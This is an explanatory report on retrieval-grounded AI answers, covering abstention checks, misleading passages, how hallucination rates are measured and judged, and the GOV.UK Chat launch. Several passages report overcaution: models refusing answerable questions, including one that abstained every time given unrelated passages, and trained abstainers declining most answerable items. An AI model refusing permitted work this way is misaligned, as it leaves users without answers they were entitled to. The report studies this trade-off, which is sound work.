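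More text tends to raise the scores whether or not it helps, so the program corrects each of the three scores for the number of passages and then adds them. If the total is below a cutoff, the system can abstain or search again.

When Chen and colleagues put this check in front of their 12 models, the average share of insufficient cases that the models answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, and the share of sufficient cases they answered fell from 86.1% to 78.3%. At these rates, if 100 of every 1,000 questions had insufficient evidence, the check would block 12 or 13 unsupported answers and about 70 answers to questions that the documents cover. The two numbers would be equal only if about 38% of questions had insufficient evidence. The check can still be worthwhile below that level, because some of the 70 answers would have been wrong anyway and a wrong answer may do more harm than a refusal.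 It is a poor choice when the documents answer nearly every question, as the manual might for a dishwasher chatbot.

Joren and colleagues propose a less drastic rule that combines the sufficiency judgment with the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. A simple statistical model uses both to predict whether the answer will be wrong, and the developer decides how much risk to accept. The system can then keep a confident answer even when the passages have a gap. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised accuracy by up to about 10% among the questions answered, though the gain varied and there was none for Gemma on Musique.

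A system can also respond to a gap by searching for the missing information. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that does this. In its example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions, and the first search finds only the medications and the diet. Before the final answer is given, a checking model compares the passages and a draft answer with the question, detects that allergies are missing, and triggers a new search for "rashes" or "adverse events".

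In Google's own test, the system answered 90.1% of 824 questions correctly while choosing among four document collections. This can be consistent with the Minecraft result, where more searching made matters worse. Continued searching can raise accuracy on questions with known answers, but the Minecraft test also had questions whose answers were nowhere in the collection. Google's figure doesn't show how the system handles such questions, or how many of the other 9.9% were wrong answers and how many were abstentions.

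### When the passage itself is wrong

A check for sufficient context will pass a document that gives a clear but false answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, measured the effect of this by asking the same questions with different passages. One question was who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", and the original passage named Tami Lynn. In the misleading version, Setiawan replaced her name with Anne Archer and placed the passage among four others that did not contain the answer. In the missing version, none of the five passages contained the answer.

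In one experiment, three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters were told to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. When the answer was missing, they answered at most 1% of the questions. When a passage was misleading, they answered 41.6% on average. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted falsehood and only 3% were correct. When asked to reason step by step about the evidence before answering, the models still answered 37.8% of the questions with misleading passages.

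The models had been told to check whether the passages contained enough information, and the misleading ones did. The models did better on questions that required combining facts from two articles, perhaps because a changed name made the articles less consistent with each other. On simpler questions, two of the three models answered more than 70% of the time. The falsehoods were artificial, and larger models might notice more of them, but no model can find a contradiction in consistent passages.

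Setiawan also tried comparing the passages with the model's memory. The model answered each question again without documents, and the system abstained if the model was reasonably confident and the two answers differed. This cut the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but it also cut the share answered with good passages from 79.3% to 33.4%. A second version used a separate classifier to look for passages that contradicted the remembered answer. It answered 14.0% of the misleading questions and 54.7% of those with good passages.

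Both versions undermine a main reason for using retrieval, which is to correct what the model remembers. A model that confidently recalled last year's minimum wage of £12.21 would reject an accurate document giving £12.71.

When the passages contradict each other, however, the prompt itself contains evidence of a problem. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ten questions with two conflicting sources each. When instructed to abstain if evidence was insufficient, neither model answered any of them. An automatic filter that checked whether answers were consistent and overlapped with the sources let through 70%, because the models had picked one source and kept to it. The instruction also made both models refuse one of ten answerable questions. The samples are very small, but the results suggest that an instruction to abstain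 can work when the conflict is plain.

Supplying documents works less well when they disagree and the answer should say so. Liu and colleagues gave three models 100 contentious questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, with passages on both sides. They measured the share of claims in each answer that one passage supported and another contradicted. An answer that acknowledged both views would have few such claims. The share was 51.3% for GPT-5.4 Mini, and prompts asking for balance lowered it by about one percentage point. For Qwen3-32B, the most strongly worded of these prompts raised the share from 53.9% to 55.8%.

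### The cost of refusing

A model that answers only from the supplied documents can be unhelpful when they lack the answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports tests of a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, with 147 answers collected under each of three control conditions. Without documents, the model answered 83.7% correctly. With retrieved passages and an instruction to answer only from them, it answered 77.6% correctly. With the same instruction and true passages on unrelated subjects, it answered none correctly because it abstained every time. For example, the model correctly answered without documents that Colin Kaepernick had played for the San Francisco 49ers, but replied "Not enough information" when given retrieved passages that lacked this fact.

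The difference between 83.7% and 77.6% is only nine answers, and there were only 37 distinct questions. They were about famous subjects that the model already knew, so documents could add little. The model also had a different instruction when it had no documents, because it could not be told to answer only from passages. The six-point loss therefore doesn't show how retrieval would affect answers about a company's private records. The result with unrelated passages is more informative, because the model had the same instruction as it did with retrieved passages. It shows that restricting a model to the supplied passages can completely suppress what it already knows, which is a fault in a general assistant but correct behaviour in a chatbot that must answer from a manual.

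One small model always abstained while others answered most of the questions they should have declined, but the models received very different passages.

| Test | What the passages contained | Share answered despite an instruction to abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Fasolino | True statements on other subjects | 0% |
| Setiawan, missing | Highly ranked passages without the answer | Up to 1% |
| Chen and colleagues | Related passages, often lacking one necessary fact | 40% to 99% |
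| Setiawan, misleading | A clear but false answer | 14% to 74% |

Models seem to abstain easily when nothing in the passages resembles an answer, and less easily as the passages get closer to one. This probably explains much, but not all, of the difference. Setiawan's passages that lacked the answer also came from a search and were often on the right subject, yet his models almost never answered. He had them fill in a form that first required them to choose "answer" or "abstain", whereas Chen and colleagues let the models write a short reply. Forcing an explicit decision may have made abstention more likely. The two studies also used different models, and no experiment here varies the passages, the form of the reply and the model separately.

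The same model can make up answers when the documents lack the needed information and abstain when they contain it. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), models often abstained when a passage was visibly incomplete but made up an answer when the question seemed answerable from general knowledge. They also abstained when they had enough information. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a large model, did so 12% of the time, and smaller models tended to do so more often.

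Training a model to abstain has not removed the trade-off so far. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, in 400 of which they had replaced the answer with "I don't know" because the context was insufficient. But on Musique, abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, which other researchers had trained to abstain. It correctly declined 89.3% of their unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the questions that the wiki could answer.

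## How are the remaining errors measured?

To find out how often a grounded system still makes mistakes, researchers ask it a sample of questions and split each answer into separate claims. They check each claim against the supplied documents and, separately, against the truth, then combine the results into an error rate. Their choices at each step can change that rate a lot, even if the system stays the same.

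### From an answer to an error rate

A company that wants to know how many errors its customers will see needs to test the system on a random sample of their actual questions, including some that the documents do not answer. Deliberately hard questions, like those in the legal study, are better for finding weaknesses.

*RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the next steps with a chatbot that answers questions about a free trial. The chatbot works from four sentences: (1) only the free-trial plan qualifies for an extension; (2) only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity; (3) the trial lasts 14 days; and (4) eligible users may request one extension of seven days. When a user asks for the rules, the chatbot answers with five claims.

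| Claim in the answer | Compared with the documents |
|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required | Contradicted |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | Supported |
| Verified new users can get one seven-day extension | Supported |
| The trial includes priority email support | Not in the documents |

Yu and colleagues' checking software, RT4CHART, uses a language model to split the answer into claims. That model does not see the documents, so they cannot influence how it words the claims. The software then compares each claim with short, overlapping blocks of the documents, because a model that reads everything at once can miss a contradiction. Finally, it checks the claim against the whole text, which combines information from different blocks. For example, if the blocks are two sentences long, no single block supports the claim about the extension,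 because the rules on who qualifies and the length of the extension are in different blocks.

Three of the five claims fail, so the error rate by claim, which measures how much of the text is unreliable, is 60%. Yu and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if any claim in it fails, so the rate by answer is 100%. This second rate measures how often a user receives an answer containing an error. If the chatbot had got the first two claims right and invented only the email support, the rate would have been 20% by claim but still 100% by answer.

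The rate by claim also depends on how finely the software splits the text. If it split the claim about the extension into three (who qualifies, how many extensions they get, and how long an extension lasts), the answer would have seven claims, and the invented email support would make the rate 14% instead of 20%. The rate also depends on how answers are combined. If the chatbot also gave a correct answer with only one claim, pooling that claim with the original five would give one error in six, or 17%, while averaging the two answers' rates of 20% and 0% would give 10%.

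To check whether the claims are true, the researcher has to look beyond the documents, perhaps by asking the company. The trial may include email support after all, or the company may have shortened the trial to seven days since writing the documents. This check takes more work, and many automatic tools test only whether the documents support the answer.

### Experts, classifiers and automated judges

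Experts can check both whether the sources support an answer and whether the answer is true. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. Professional journalists took part in the assessment. A study this large is hard to repeat for every new model version.

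People also overlook errors. Many researchers test their checking software on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which human annotators marked passages that the source text did not support. Yu and colleagues report that when two people independently annotated 408 of these answers again, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Under the old labels, software would have lost points for correctly flagging passages that the original annotators missed.

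The automatic alternatives are trained classifiers and automated judges. A trained classifier is usually a small model that has learned from labelled examples to tell whether a text supports a statement. An automated judge is typically a larger, general-purpose language model that grades answers by following written instructions.

*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) compared the classifier MiniCheck with a 14-billion-parameter judge on the same sentences. It measured how often each checker rated a randomly chosen unsupported sentence as more likely to be unsupported than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing would give 50%. On RAGTruth, MiniCheck scored 83.1% and the judge scored 85.3%, but the judge needed about 28 times as much computation. The judge's lead was larger on summaries of meetings, at 88.1% against 78.8%.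 Both did worse on short answers to factual questions, where the judge scored 71.4% and MiniCheck 64.7%.

Bouke also tested a method that needs neither a trained classifier nor a judge. It compares the probability a language model assigns to each sentence with and without the documents in the prompt. If removing the documents makes a sentence much less likely, the sentence probably came from them. With a small model, this method scored 71.7% on RAGTruth using about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation. It is least reliable on short factual answers, because a model that learned the answer in training assigns it a high probability either way.

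A checker that ranks sentences well can still give a misleading error rate, because the rate depends on how suspicious an answer has to be before the checker flags it. Sensitivity is the share of faulty answers that the checker flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are right. Yu and colleagues measured both on the 408 newly annotated answers. The last column is sensitivity divided by precision.

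| Checker | Precision | Sensitivity | Answers flagged for every 100 faulty ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, a trained classifier | 92.1% | 23.3% | 25 |
| HHEM, a trained classifier from the company Vectara | 100% | 26.9% | 27 |
| RT4CHART with GPT-4o mini as judge | 84.5% | 71.8% | 85 |
| RT4CHART with GLM-4.7 as judge | 80.8% | 98.3% | 122 |

Every answer that HHEM flagged was faulty, but it missed nearly three quarters of the faulty answers, so a developer who relied on it would report about a quarter of the real error rate. With GLM-4.7 as its judge, RT4CHART missed almost no faulty answers but raised enough false alarms to overstate the error rate by about a fifth. With GPT-4o mini as its judge, it understated the rate by 15%.

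On a larger set of 2,675 answers, HHEM did better and found 60.8% of the faulty ones, while RT4CHART found 92.0% with GPT-4o mini and 99.2% with GLM-4.7. Yu and colleagues had relabelled that set, reviewing only the cases where a language model disagreed with the original labels. This method may favour checkers that also use a language model.

### Three judges and 916 repaired answers

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked what software should do with an answer once a checker has flagged it. They ran a trained classifier on 2,700 RAGTruth answers, and it flagged 916. Human annotators had marked 740 of these as faulty and 176 as clean. The classifier missed another 203 faulty answers, so these received no repair.

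The researchers' software split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims. A language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, then estimated the probability that the source supported each claim, and the 3,014 claims below 50% went on to repair. The researchers compared three methods:

- Deletion removes the claim.
- Source text replaces the claim with the most similar passage from the source. If the replacement fails a check, the software deletes the claim.
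- Rewriting has a smaller model reword the claim. If the new wording fails the check, the software tries source text, and then deletion.

The check looks for numbers, dates or names that are not in the source, and tests again whether the source supports the new text. In one case, a news article said that a woman could face 15 years in prison, and the answer claimed that she "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source did not support the date. Deletion removed the whole claim, while the other two methods kept the correct part about the possible prison term.

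Three language models then judged every answer in its original form and after each repair. They counted an answer as hallucinatory if it contained even one unsupported passage.

| | Untouched | Deletion | Source text | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinatory, according to Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Hallucinatory, according to Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
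| Hallucinatory, according to Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| Claims kept | 100% | 62.0% | 71.6% | 79.3% |
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |

The last column shows how much the results depend on the judge. Qwen classified 65.2% of the rewritten answers as hallucinatory and Gemma 97.7%, although both judged the same answers with the same sources and instructions. Agreement between pairs of judges, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.07 to 0.48, compared with 0.77 for the graders in the legal study.

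All three judges labelled fewer answers as hallucinatory after every kind of repair, and the fewest after deletion. But deletion lowered the rate by 39 percentage points according to Qwen's labels and by only 4 according to Gemma's, so the evidence that repair helps is much stronger than the evidence of how much it helps. Qwen's figure may be too high, since the same model had chosen which claims to repair. The totals also depend on the mix of answers. By Qwen's labels, deletion lowered the rate by 48 points for both summaries and answers to questions, but by only 34 points for texts describing a set of data, which made up 63% of the sample.

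Deletion leads partly because the measure favors shorter answers, which have fewer places for an error. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired answers were useful, and the amount of text kept is a poor measure of usefulness. In a description of a restaurant, the source-text method replaced a claim about the ambience with a complaint that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming", and the replacement counted as text kept.

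The repairs also changed 83.5% of the answers that human annotators had marked clean. Of the claims Qwen picked for repair that the researchers could match to the human annotations, the annotators had marked only 40% as unsupported. The annotations are the original RAGTruth ones, which missed many unsupported passages, so some of these apparent false alarms may have been real errors, but the experiment can't show how many.

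### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Researchers who know how often a judge is wrong can correct the error rate it gives. They first compare the judge with careful human grading on a sample of answers to find its sensitivity and its specificity, the share of good answers that it leaves unflagged. The answers it flags are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

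Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge catches 80% of faulty answers (its sensitivity), passes 95% of good ones (its specificity), and flags 12% of all answers. The true error rate is then (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), which is 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 93 are faulty, and the judge catches 75 of them. It also flags 45 of the 907 good answers, so more than a third of its 120 flags are false alarms.

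The result depends heavily on the specificity. With a specificity of 90% instead of 95%, the same 12% would mean a true rate of 2.9%, and with 97% it would mean 11.7%. When errors are rare, the judge has far more chances to flag a good answer wrongly than to miss a bad one, so researchers need to test it on many good answers as well as on known errors.

The correction also assumes the judge is as reliable on the new answers as on those used to test it. This assumption fails in the repair study. Qwen flagged 74.4% of the untouched answers that human annotators had marked clean. Even if rewriting had removed every error, Qwen should still have flagged about 74% of the answers. It flagged only 65.2% of the rewritten answers, so the formula gives a true error rate below zero. Either some of the "clean" answers contained errors that the rewriting removed, or Qwen judges rewritten text differently.

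Another problem makes Gemma's results impossible to correct. It flagged 97.7% of the clean answers and nearly all of the faulty ones, so sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is only about 0.02. The correction divides by this number, so a change of one percentage point in the flagged rate would move the estimate by about 50 points.

### How many answers are enough?

Even with a perfect judge, a sample of answers gives only an estimate. If *p* is the error rate in a random sample of *n* answers, the usual 95% margin of error is

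margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

When a test of 200 answers finds an error rate of 17%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 12% and 22%. The legal study's error rate for Lexis+ AI, 17% on 202 questions, has about the same margin. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

The margin-of-error formula is unreliable when the sample contains no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. A better upper limit is the highest true error rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no errors, which is about 3/*n* for a sample of *n* answers. A system that makes no errors in 300 answers could still have an error rate of about 1%.

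Correcting for an imperfect judge makes the estimate less precise. If the judge in the earlier example flags 12% of 200 answers, the margin of error is 4.5 points before the correction. The correction divides this margin by 0.75, which raises it to 6 points, not counting uncertainty about the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

Counting claims instead of answers can make a study look more precise than it is. The repair study's 7,926 claims come from only 916 answers, and claims in the same answer often share a cause of error, such as a misread table. Mulakkayala and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole answers. They also gained precision by applying every repair to the same answers. Measured with Gemma's labels, rewriting lowered the hallucination rate by only 1.5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval, from 0.6 to 2.5, excludes zero.

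### What current leaderboards count

AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and states that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. This is similar to the open rubric that Kalai and colleagues recommend. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

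Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* reports that the current version has 3,000 questions. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected others. These changes lowered models' scores by two points on average, so older and newer scores are not directly comparable.

The page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

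hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Because the denominator excludes correct answers, the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not how often its answers are wrong.

The difference is large for Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, which had the best net score (right answers minus wrong ones) in late 2026. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining 21% that it answered wrongly, was therefore about 57%.

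Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at about 4%. Voss (2026) writes in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that the model hallucinates "at 4.2% on factual questions", but the rate covers only the questions it did not answer correctly. Voss also reports that it answered at least 45% correctly, so wrong answers make up at most 2.3% of all the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon makes fewer errors than Claude Fable 5.2 but also gives fewer correct answers, so which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

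*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, similarly misdefines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which under that definition would add up to 142% of the answers. The correct denominator is the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, so the model was wrong on 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions.

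A model also doesn't need to know much to have a low hallucination rate. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, had the third-lowest rate in late 2026, at 8%. A model that abstained on every question would have had a net score of zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested. The rate is more useful for comparing models with the same accuracy. In 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered 39% of questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, so Grok 4 was wrong on 39% of all questions and GPT-5 on 49%.

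Vectara's leaderboard tests a different ability, summarising supplied documents. Vectara's HHEM classifier scores whether each summary is consistent with its document. Voss gives the share of inconsistent summaries in July 2026 as 7% for GPT-5.4, 5% for a Mistral model and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These rates can't be compared with AA-Omniscience's because they are shares of summaries. They may also be too low, because HHEM missed many faulty answers in the tests by Yu and colleagues, although it may perform differently on Vectara's documents.

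In the document-based part of Google DeepMind's FACTS tests, automated judges check whether the document supports the whole answer. They also reject answers that do not properly address the request, which prevents a model from scoring well with a short, safe answer that leaves out what the user wanted.

| Test | What the model receives | What counts against it | The result is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
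| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | A question | A wrong answer | Questions not answered correctly |
| Vectara | A document to summarise | A summary the document does not support | Summaries |
| FACTS, document-based part | A document and a request | An unsupported answer, or one that does not address the request | Answers |

A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another because they reward different behaviour. Suppose a document gives the old minimum wage of £12.21. A model that repeats that figure passes the Vectara and FACTS tests, while one that corrects it to £12.71 from memory fails them. On a closed-book test, only £12.71 would be right.

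Gemini 2.5 Flash beat OpenAI's o3 on the document-based part of FACTS but lost to it on the closed-book part. Its results on the other two tests were similarly split. It had the lowest of the three Vectara rates that Voss quotes, but Jackson and colleagues found that a high hallucination rate made its answers on AA-Omniscience unreliable. Someone choosing a model to summarise company documents could still reasonably have picked it.

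Some newer tests measure groundedness and usefulness together. For Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, Artificial Analysis has three judges grade each piece of work against a list of requirements and check it against the source documents. Work that meets every requirement still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. A model could not do well just by deleting doubtful claims, because its work would then fail some of the requirements.

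### Answers that change between runs

A language model can give different answers to the same question, because software usually picks each word partly at random. In AA-Omniscience, each model gets each question only once. Jackson and colleagues justify this by showing that the overall scores of several models barely changed over ten repetitions. But individual answers can change while the overall score stays steady, since an answer that goes from right to wrong cancels out one that goes from wrong to right.

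Researchers can measure how consistently a model answers correctly by repeating each question and counting how often the model is right every time. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of questions about scientific images, runs each of its 161 tasks three times. The top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 of them, or 64%. Many models solved a similar number of tasks at least once, but the leading ones did so much more consistently. This standard is demanding, since a system with an independent 90% chance of being right on each attempt would be right all three times on only 73% of questions.

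For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested consistency over a longer period by asking leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then graded by hand several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The five criteria were consistency, factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions. To be consistent, a chatbot had to give materially the same answer over time and when the wording of the question changed.

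Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claims behind some of the more sensitive questions. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Other errors were more common, such as presenting old information as current or giving the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Because there were only 22 questions, the results show what kinds of error occur better than they show how often.

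A daily test can catch errors that a single run would miss, but it does not show what caused them. An answer may change by chance, because the company has updated the model, or because a search has found different pages. It may also change because the facts have changed, as it should. A chatbot that still gives last year's minimum wage every day is consistent, so it would take Full Fact's separate check for current information to catch the error.

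## What happened when a government restricted a chatbot to its own guidance?

GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot in the British government's mobile app that answers questions about tax, benefits, driving and other public services. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which built it, has restricted it to guidance on the government's website, GOV.UK, and reports that 90% of its answers are accurate. Tax specialists who tried it in May 2026, the month of its official launch, found some answers helpful and others wrong enough to cost a user money.

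### From prototype to launch

GDS built the first prototype in July 2023 with a model from OpenAI. Staff tested it among themselves, then with a dozen users, and then invited 1,000 people to try it. As GDS reported in *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), experts checked a sample of the answers and found that they fell short of the accuracy GOV.UK needs. A few answers contained hallucinations, mostly in reply to ambiguous or inappropriate questions. The software left other questions unanswered because it treated each web page as one passage, and some pages were too long for the model.

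GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes the two public pilots that followed. The first began in late 2024 with a web version, which 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. The second ran in the app for four weeks in October 2025, and 641 people asked 2,670 questions. By then GDS had switched to Anthropic's Claude models.

GDS opened the chatbot to everyone with the app on 26 March 2026 but did not publicise it until 14 May. In the weeks between, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). GDS is exploring whether the chatbot could carry out simple transactions for users (*GOV.UK has entered the chat*, 2025).

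### How it answers a question

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages. In the app pilot, the chatbot searches about 100,000 of them, according to GDS's transparency record, *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025). Software removed documents that were likely to contain personal data or were unsuitable for a chatbot, then split the remaining pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. Each passage keeps the headings above it, so a sentence about an exception stays attached to the name of the benefit it concerns. When a department publishes or changes a page, the publishing system sends the new version to the search index, so the chatbot can use a new minimum wage figure without retraining.

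By the launch, the government was describing the collection as 80,000 pages of guidance. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) points out that the collection excludes the manuals of HMRC, the tax authority, which explain many rules in more detail.

The chatbot rejects any message that contains an email address, phone number or card number. Otherwise a language model, Claude Sonnet 4 in the pilot, decides how to handle it. In *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GDS's engineers say the model chooses from a fixed set of responses. It might greet someone who has only written "hello", tell someone else that it can't give advice, or pass on a question such as "What free childcare am I entitled to?" for an answer. If a question is ambiguous, the chatbot asks the user to clarify it. GDS added these requests for clarification after the web pilot, in which some people got no answer because of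 how they had worded their questions.

The search ranks passages by how closely their meaning matches the question, then adjusts the ranking to favour current guidance and the more relevant types of document. Claude receives the highest-ranked passages, with instructions to answer only from GOV.UK guidance and to ignore what it learned in training. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the chatbot gives a partial answer and directs the user to the most relevant pages.

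A language model checks the draft for advice, unsuitable language or tone, and poor quality, and can block it before the parent sees it. If the draft passes, the parent sees the answer with links to the pages Claude used. The check could easily miss a well-written answer that leaves out a condition.

The chatbot also uses earlier messages to interpret new ones. The official guide, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), recommends clearing the earlier messages before changing the subject, because this makes the answers more accurate.

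Answers take 10.7 seconds on average. In a test with 144 people, satisfaction rose when GDS simulated faster answers. GDS could show each answer as Claude writes it, but it would first have to redesign some of its safety checks, since a check on the finished draft would run after users had already seen part of it.

### What GDS counts as accurate

GDS's engineers judge changes to the system by six criteria.

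| Criterion | What GDS looks for |
|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer strictly follows the retrieved GOV.UK content |
| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and the chatbot handles out-of-scope questions correctly |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK |
| Factual completeness | The answer includes all the necessary details |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent |
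| Reputational safety | The risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content is low |

Because GDS checks facts against GOV.UK, its "factual accuracy" is closer to groundedness than to correctness. If a page oversimplifies a rule, an answer that repeats the page will count as accurate.

GDS automates much of the routine testing. It has a set of user questions paired with ideal answers, and a language model scores the chatbot's answers for qualities that include factual precision and factual recall. Precision is the share of the facts in an answer that are right, while recall is the share of the facts in the ideal answer that the chatbot included.

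An answer can score well on precision but badly on recall. The consumer organisation Which? asked the chatbot about tax on rental income. The answer contained five correct facts: landlords pay income tax on rent, the first £1,000 is tax-free, one reporting limit applies at £2,500 and another at £10,000, and new landlords must register by 5 October. It left out three others: landlords must choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses, they cannot simply deduct mortgage interest as an expense, and new digital reporting rules apply to those earning more than £50,000. If the ideal answer consisted of these eight facts, the chatbot's precision would be 100% and its recall 5/8, or 63%.

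People also grade the answers. For the web pilot, GDS worked with HMRC specialists to score answers for accuracy, according to *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). GDS reviewed 1,084 question-and-answer pairs from that pilot, along with 419 whole conversations. It later reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions from the app pilot. Software now monitors live conversations and flags possible problems for human review.

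The accuracy score rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. GDS credits both its data scientists and better underlying models, without separating their effects. It doesn't say whether the 90% comes from either set of hand-checked answers, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Baroness Lloyd told Parliament in March 2026 that the assessment included "independent evaluation", but she gave no separate accuracy figure.

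The chatbot answers 88% of in-scope questions. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to those answers, out of every 1,000 in-scope questions, 792 get an accurate answer, 88 get an inaccurate one and 120 get none.

Many of those 88 answers would contain nothing invented. GDS's assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, and they often mark answers down for covering only part of a question. The answer about rental income would probably fail by that standard. This makes the 90% more impressive than it would be under a looser definition, but GDS does not report what share of the inaccurate answers were false rather than incomplete.

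User satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy here. In 2023, just under 65% of 157 survey respondents were satisfied with the prototype, and nearly 70% found its answers useful. In the app pilot, 64% were satisfied with the chatbot and 73% found it useful, although it had become much more accurate. GDS analysed only 45 responses to the pilot survey, so the 64% figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

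Comparisons with the alternatives are less complete. GDS found the chatbot faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK alone, but only comparable to using the site's search box. It also reports that the chatbot scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer AI assistants. The Open Data Institute tested general-purpose models on more than 22,000 such questions and found serious errors, including an answer from Llama 3.1 8B that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. However, the institute generated its own questions, so its results can't be compared directly with GDS's 90%.

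Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, went further and told *The Times* that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". None of the methods GDS lists for its two pilots involved giving the same questions to helpline staff.

### Tests by tax specialists

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for the public, asked the chatbot common tax questions in May 2026. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes three of them.

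| Question | The chatbot's answer | LITRG's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Does someone with £5,000 of bank interest need to file a tax return? | The savings threshold is £10,000, but other factors may require a return | Correct and useful |
| Is capital gains tax due on a house given to a sister? | No | Incorrect, because tax may be due |
| Must someone with a £33,000 pension repay the winter fuel payment? | No, with a later suggestion to check the income threshold | Potentially misleading, because other income also counts |

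The answer about the house is the most serious error. Tax law generally treats a gift as a sale at market value. Suppose someone bought a second home for £150,000 and gives it to a sister when it is worth £250,000. The giver receives no money but has made a gain of £100,000, before costs and allowances. They may owe tax on that gain, so the chatbot's answer is false for them.

The winter fuel answer is right for some people. Pensioners have to repay the money if their total taxable income is above £35,000, so someone with a £33,000 pension can keep it if they have no other income, but not if they also have £3,000 of taxable rent. The chatbot linked to the correct guidance, but LITRG worries that people will read the confident first line and stop. A question about other income would have settled whether the person could keep the money. But GDS designed the clarifying questions for ambiguous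 wording, and here the wording was clear but information about the person's finances was missing.

LITRG concluded that the chatbot was less accurate on tax than GDS's 90% figure, but acknowledged that its sample was much smaller. Both findings could be right, because the 90% is an average across all topics and accuracy on tax could be lower. Tax was among the subjects people asked about most after the March release.

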